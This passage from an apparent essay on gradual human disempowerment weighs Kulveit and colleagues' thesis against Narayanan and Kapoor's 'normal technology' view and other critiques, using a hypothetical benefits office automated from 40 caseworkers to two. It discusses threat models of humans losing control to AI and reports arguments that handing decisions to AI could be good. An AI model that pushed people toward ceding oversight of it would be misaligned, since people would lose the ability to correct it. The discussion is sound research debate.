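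Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, AI's share of GDP and the complexity of legislation. There is still little evidence of this kind. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports on an MIT study of more than 20 companies where employees were moving into supervisory roles, and describes the broader loss of influence as "a possible future, not a measured outcome". Moving into supervision could be an early stage of losing influence or a way for people to keep it.

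### Would people notice and push back?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep their influence over institutions. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They predict that organizations will adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying, monitoring and auditing what AI does. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, so the risks "will act as a natural check against ceding too much control". In their view, regulators can deal with the remaining risks, as they did with steamboats and meatpacking.

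Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person who has to approve every AI decision will either start approving them without scrutiny or lose out to a less careful competitor. But they consider this requirement an extreme form of oversight, and prefer audits, automatic cut-offs and actions that people can reverse. The benefits office could adopt all three.

The natural check they describe depends on errors being visible, though, and the benefits office makes fewer errors at each stage. They describe a similar weakness in social media, where harm is hard to attribute to a product and regulators have been slow to act. A loss of influence would probably resemble the case of social media more than that of steamboats. They expect AI to worsen inequality and concentrate power, but consider such risks unlikely to be existential.

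The argument from slow adoption is also weaker than it looks. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a change can arrive slowly and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that adoption eventually removes the need for people, however long that takes. Slow adoption gives people more time to respond, but this helps only if they notice that they need to.

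*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, challenges the economic premise. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the people who own the capital. On this view, AI systems need not own a growing share of wealth, unlike in the example above, and the likelier danger is that a few people end up with most of the power. The notes put scenarios in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its developers intend, at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though this estimate is a guess. However, owning capital may not protect people's power for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that it fails to do so when technology advances rapidly, as when the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution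 despite starting from a strong position.

The notes also argue that handing decisions to well-designed AI could be good for people, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that society can deal with gradual problems as they appear. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that people could keep control of what they care about without controlling AI systems directly. In the benefits office, each claimant might have an AI advocate that appeals every unfair decision and collects evidence against bad rules. That could give claimants more influence than they had with 40 overworked caseworkers, depending on who supplied the advocates and whether anyone in government had to listen to them.

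Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh of treating technology as the cause of change and society as passive. Their feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real technologies meet strikes, protests and changes in public mood that can reverse a trend. He is right that conflict has only a small part in both accounts. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but mostly to explain why it would weaken. The same criticism applies to some accounts of drift, though not to Rasmussen's, which includes campaigns that counteract drift for as long as someone keeps them going.

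### Small steps or lost leverage?

Drift explains how an office could go from 40 caseworkers to two without anyone choosing that result. But it leaves out the main reason Kulveit and colleagues expect harm, which is that the government no longer needs the caseworkers' cooperation. If a legislature debated the change for a year and then made it in a single vote, the caseworkers would lose just as much leverage without any drift.

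Researchers could help separate the two explanations by comparing real offices that automated gradually with ones that automated after an open debate. For each office, they could record how often complaints led to a change in the rules before and after automation. If only the gradual ones became less responsive, drift would be the main problem, and measures such as expiry dates and written dissent should help. If both became less responsive to the same degree, those measures would not be enough, and claimants would need leverage that does not depend on the office needing staff, such as a court that can strike down a rule.
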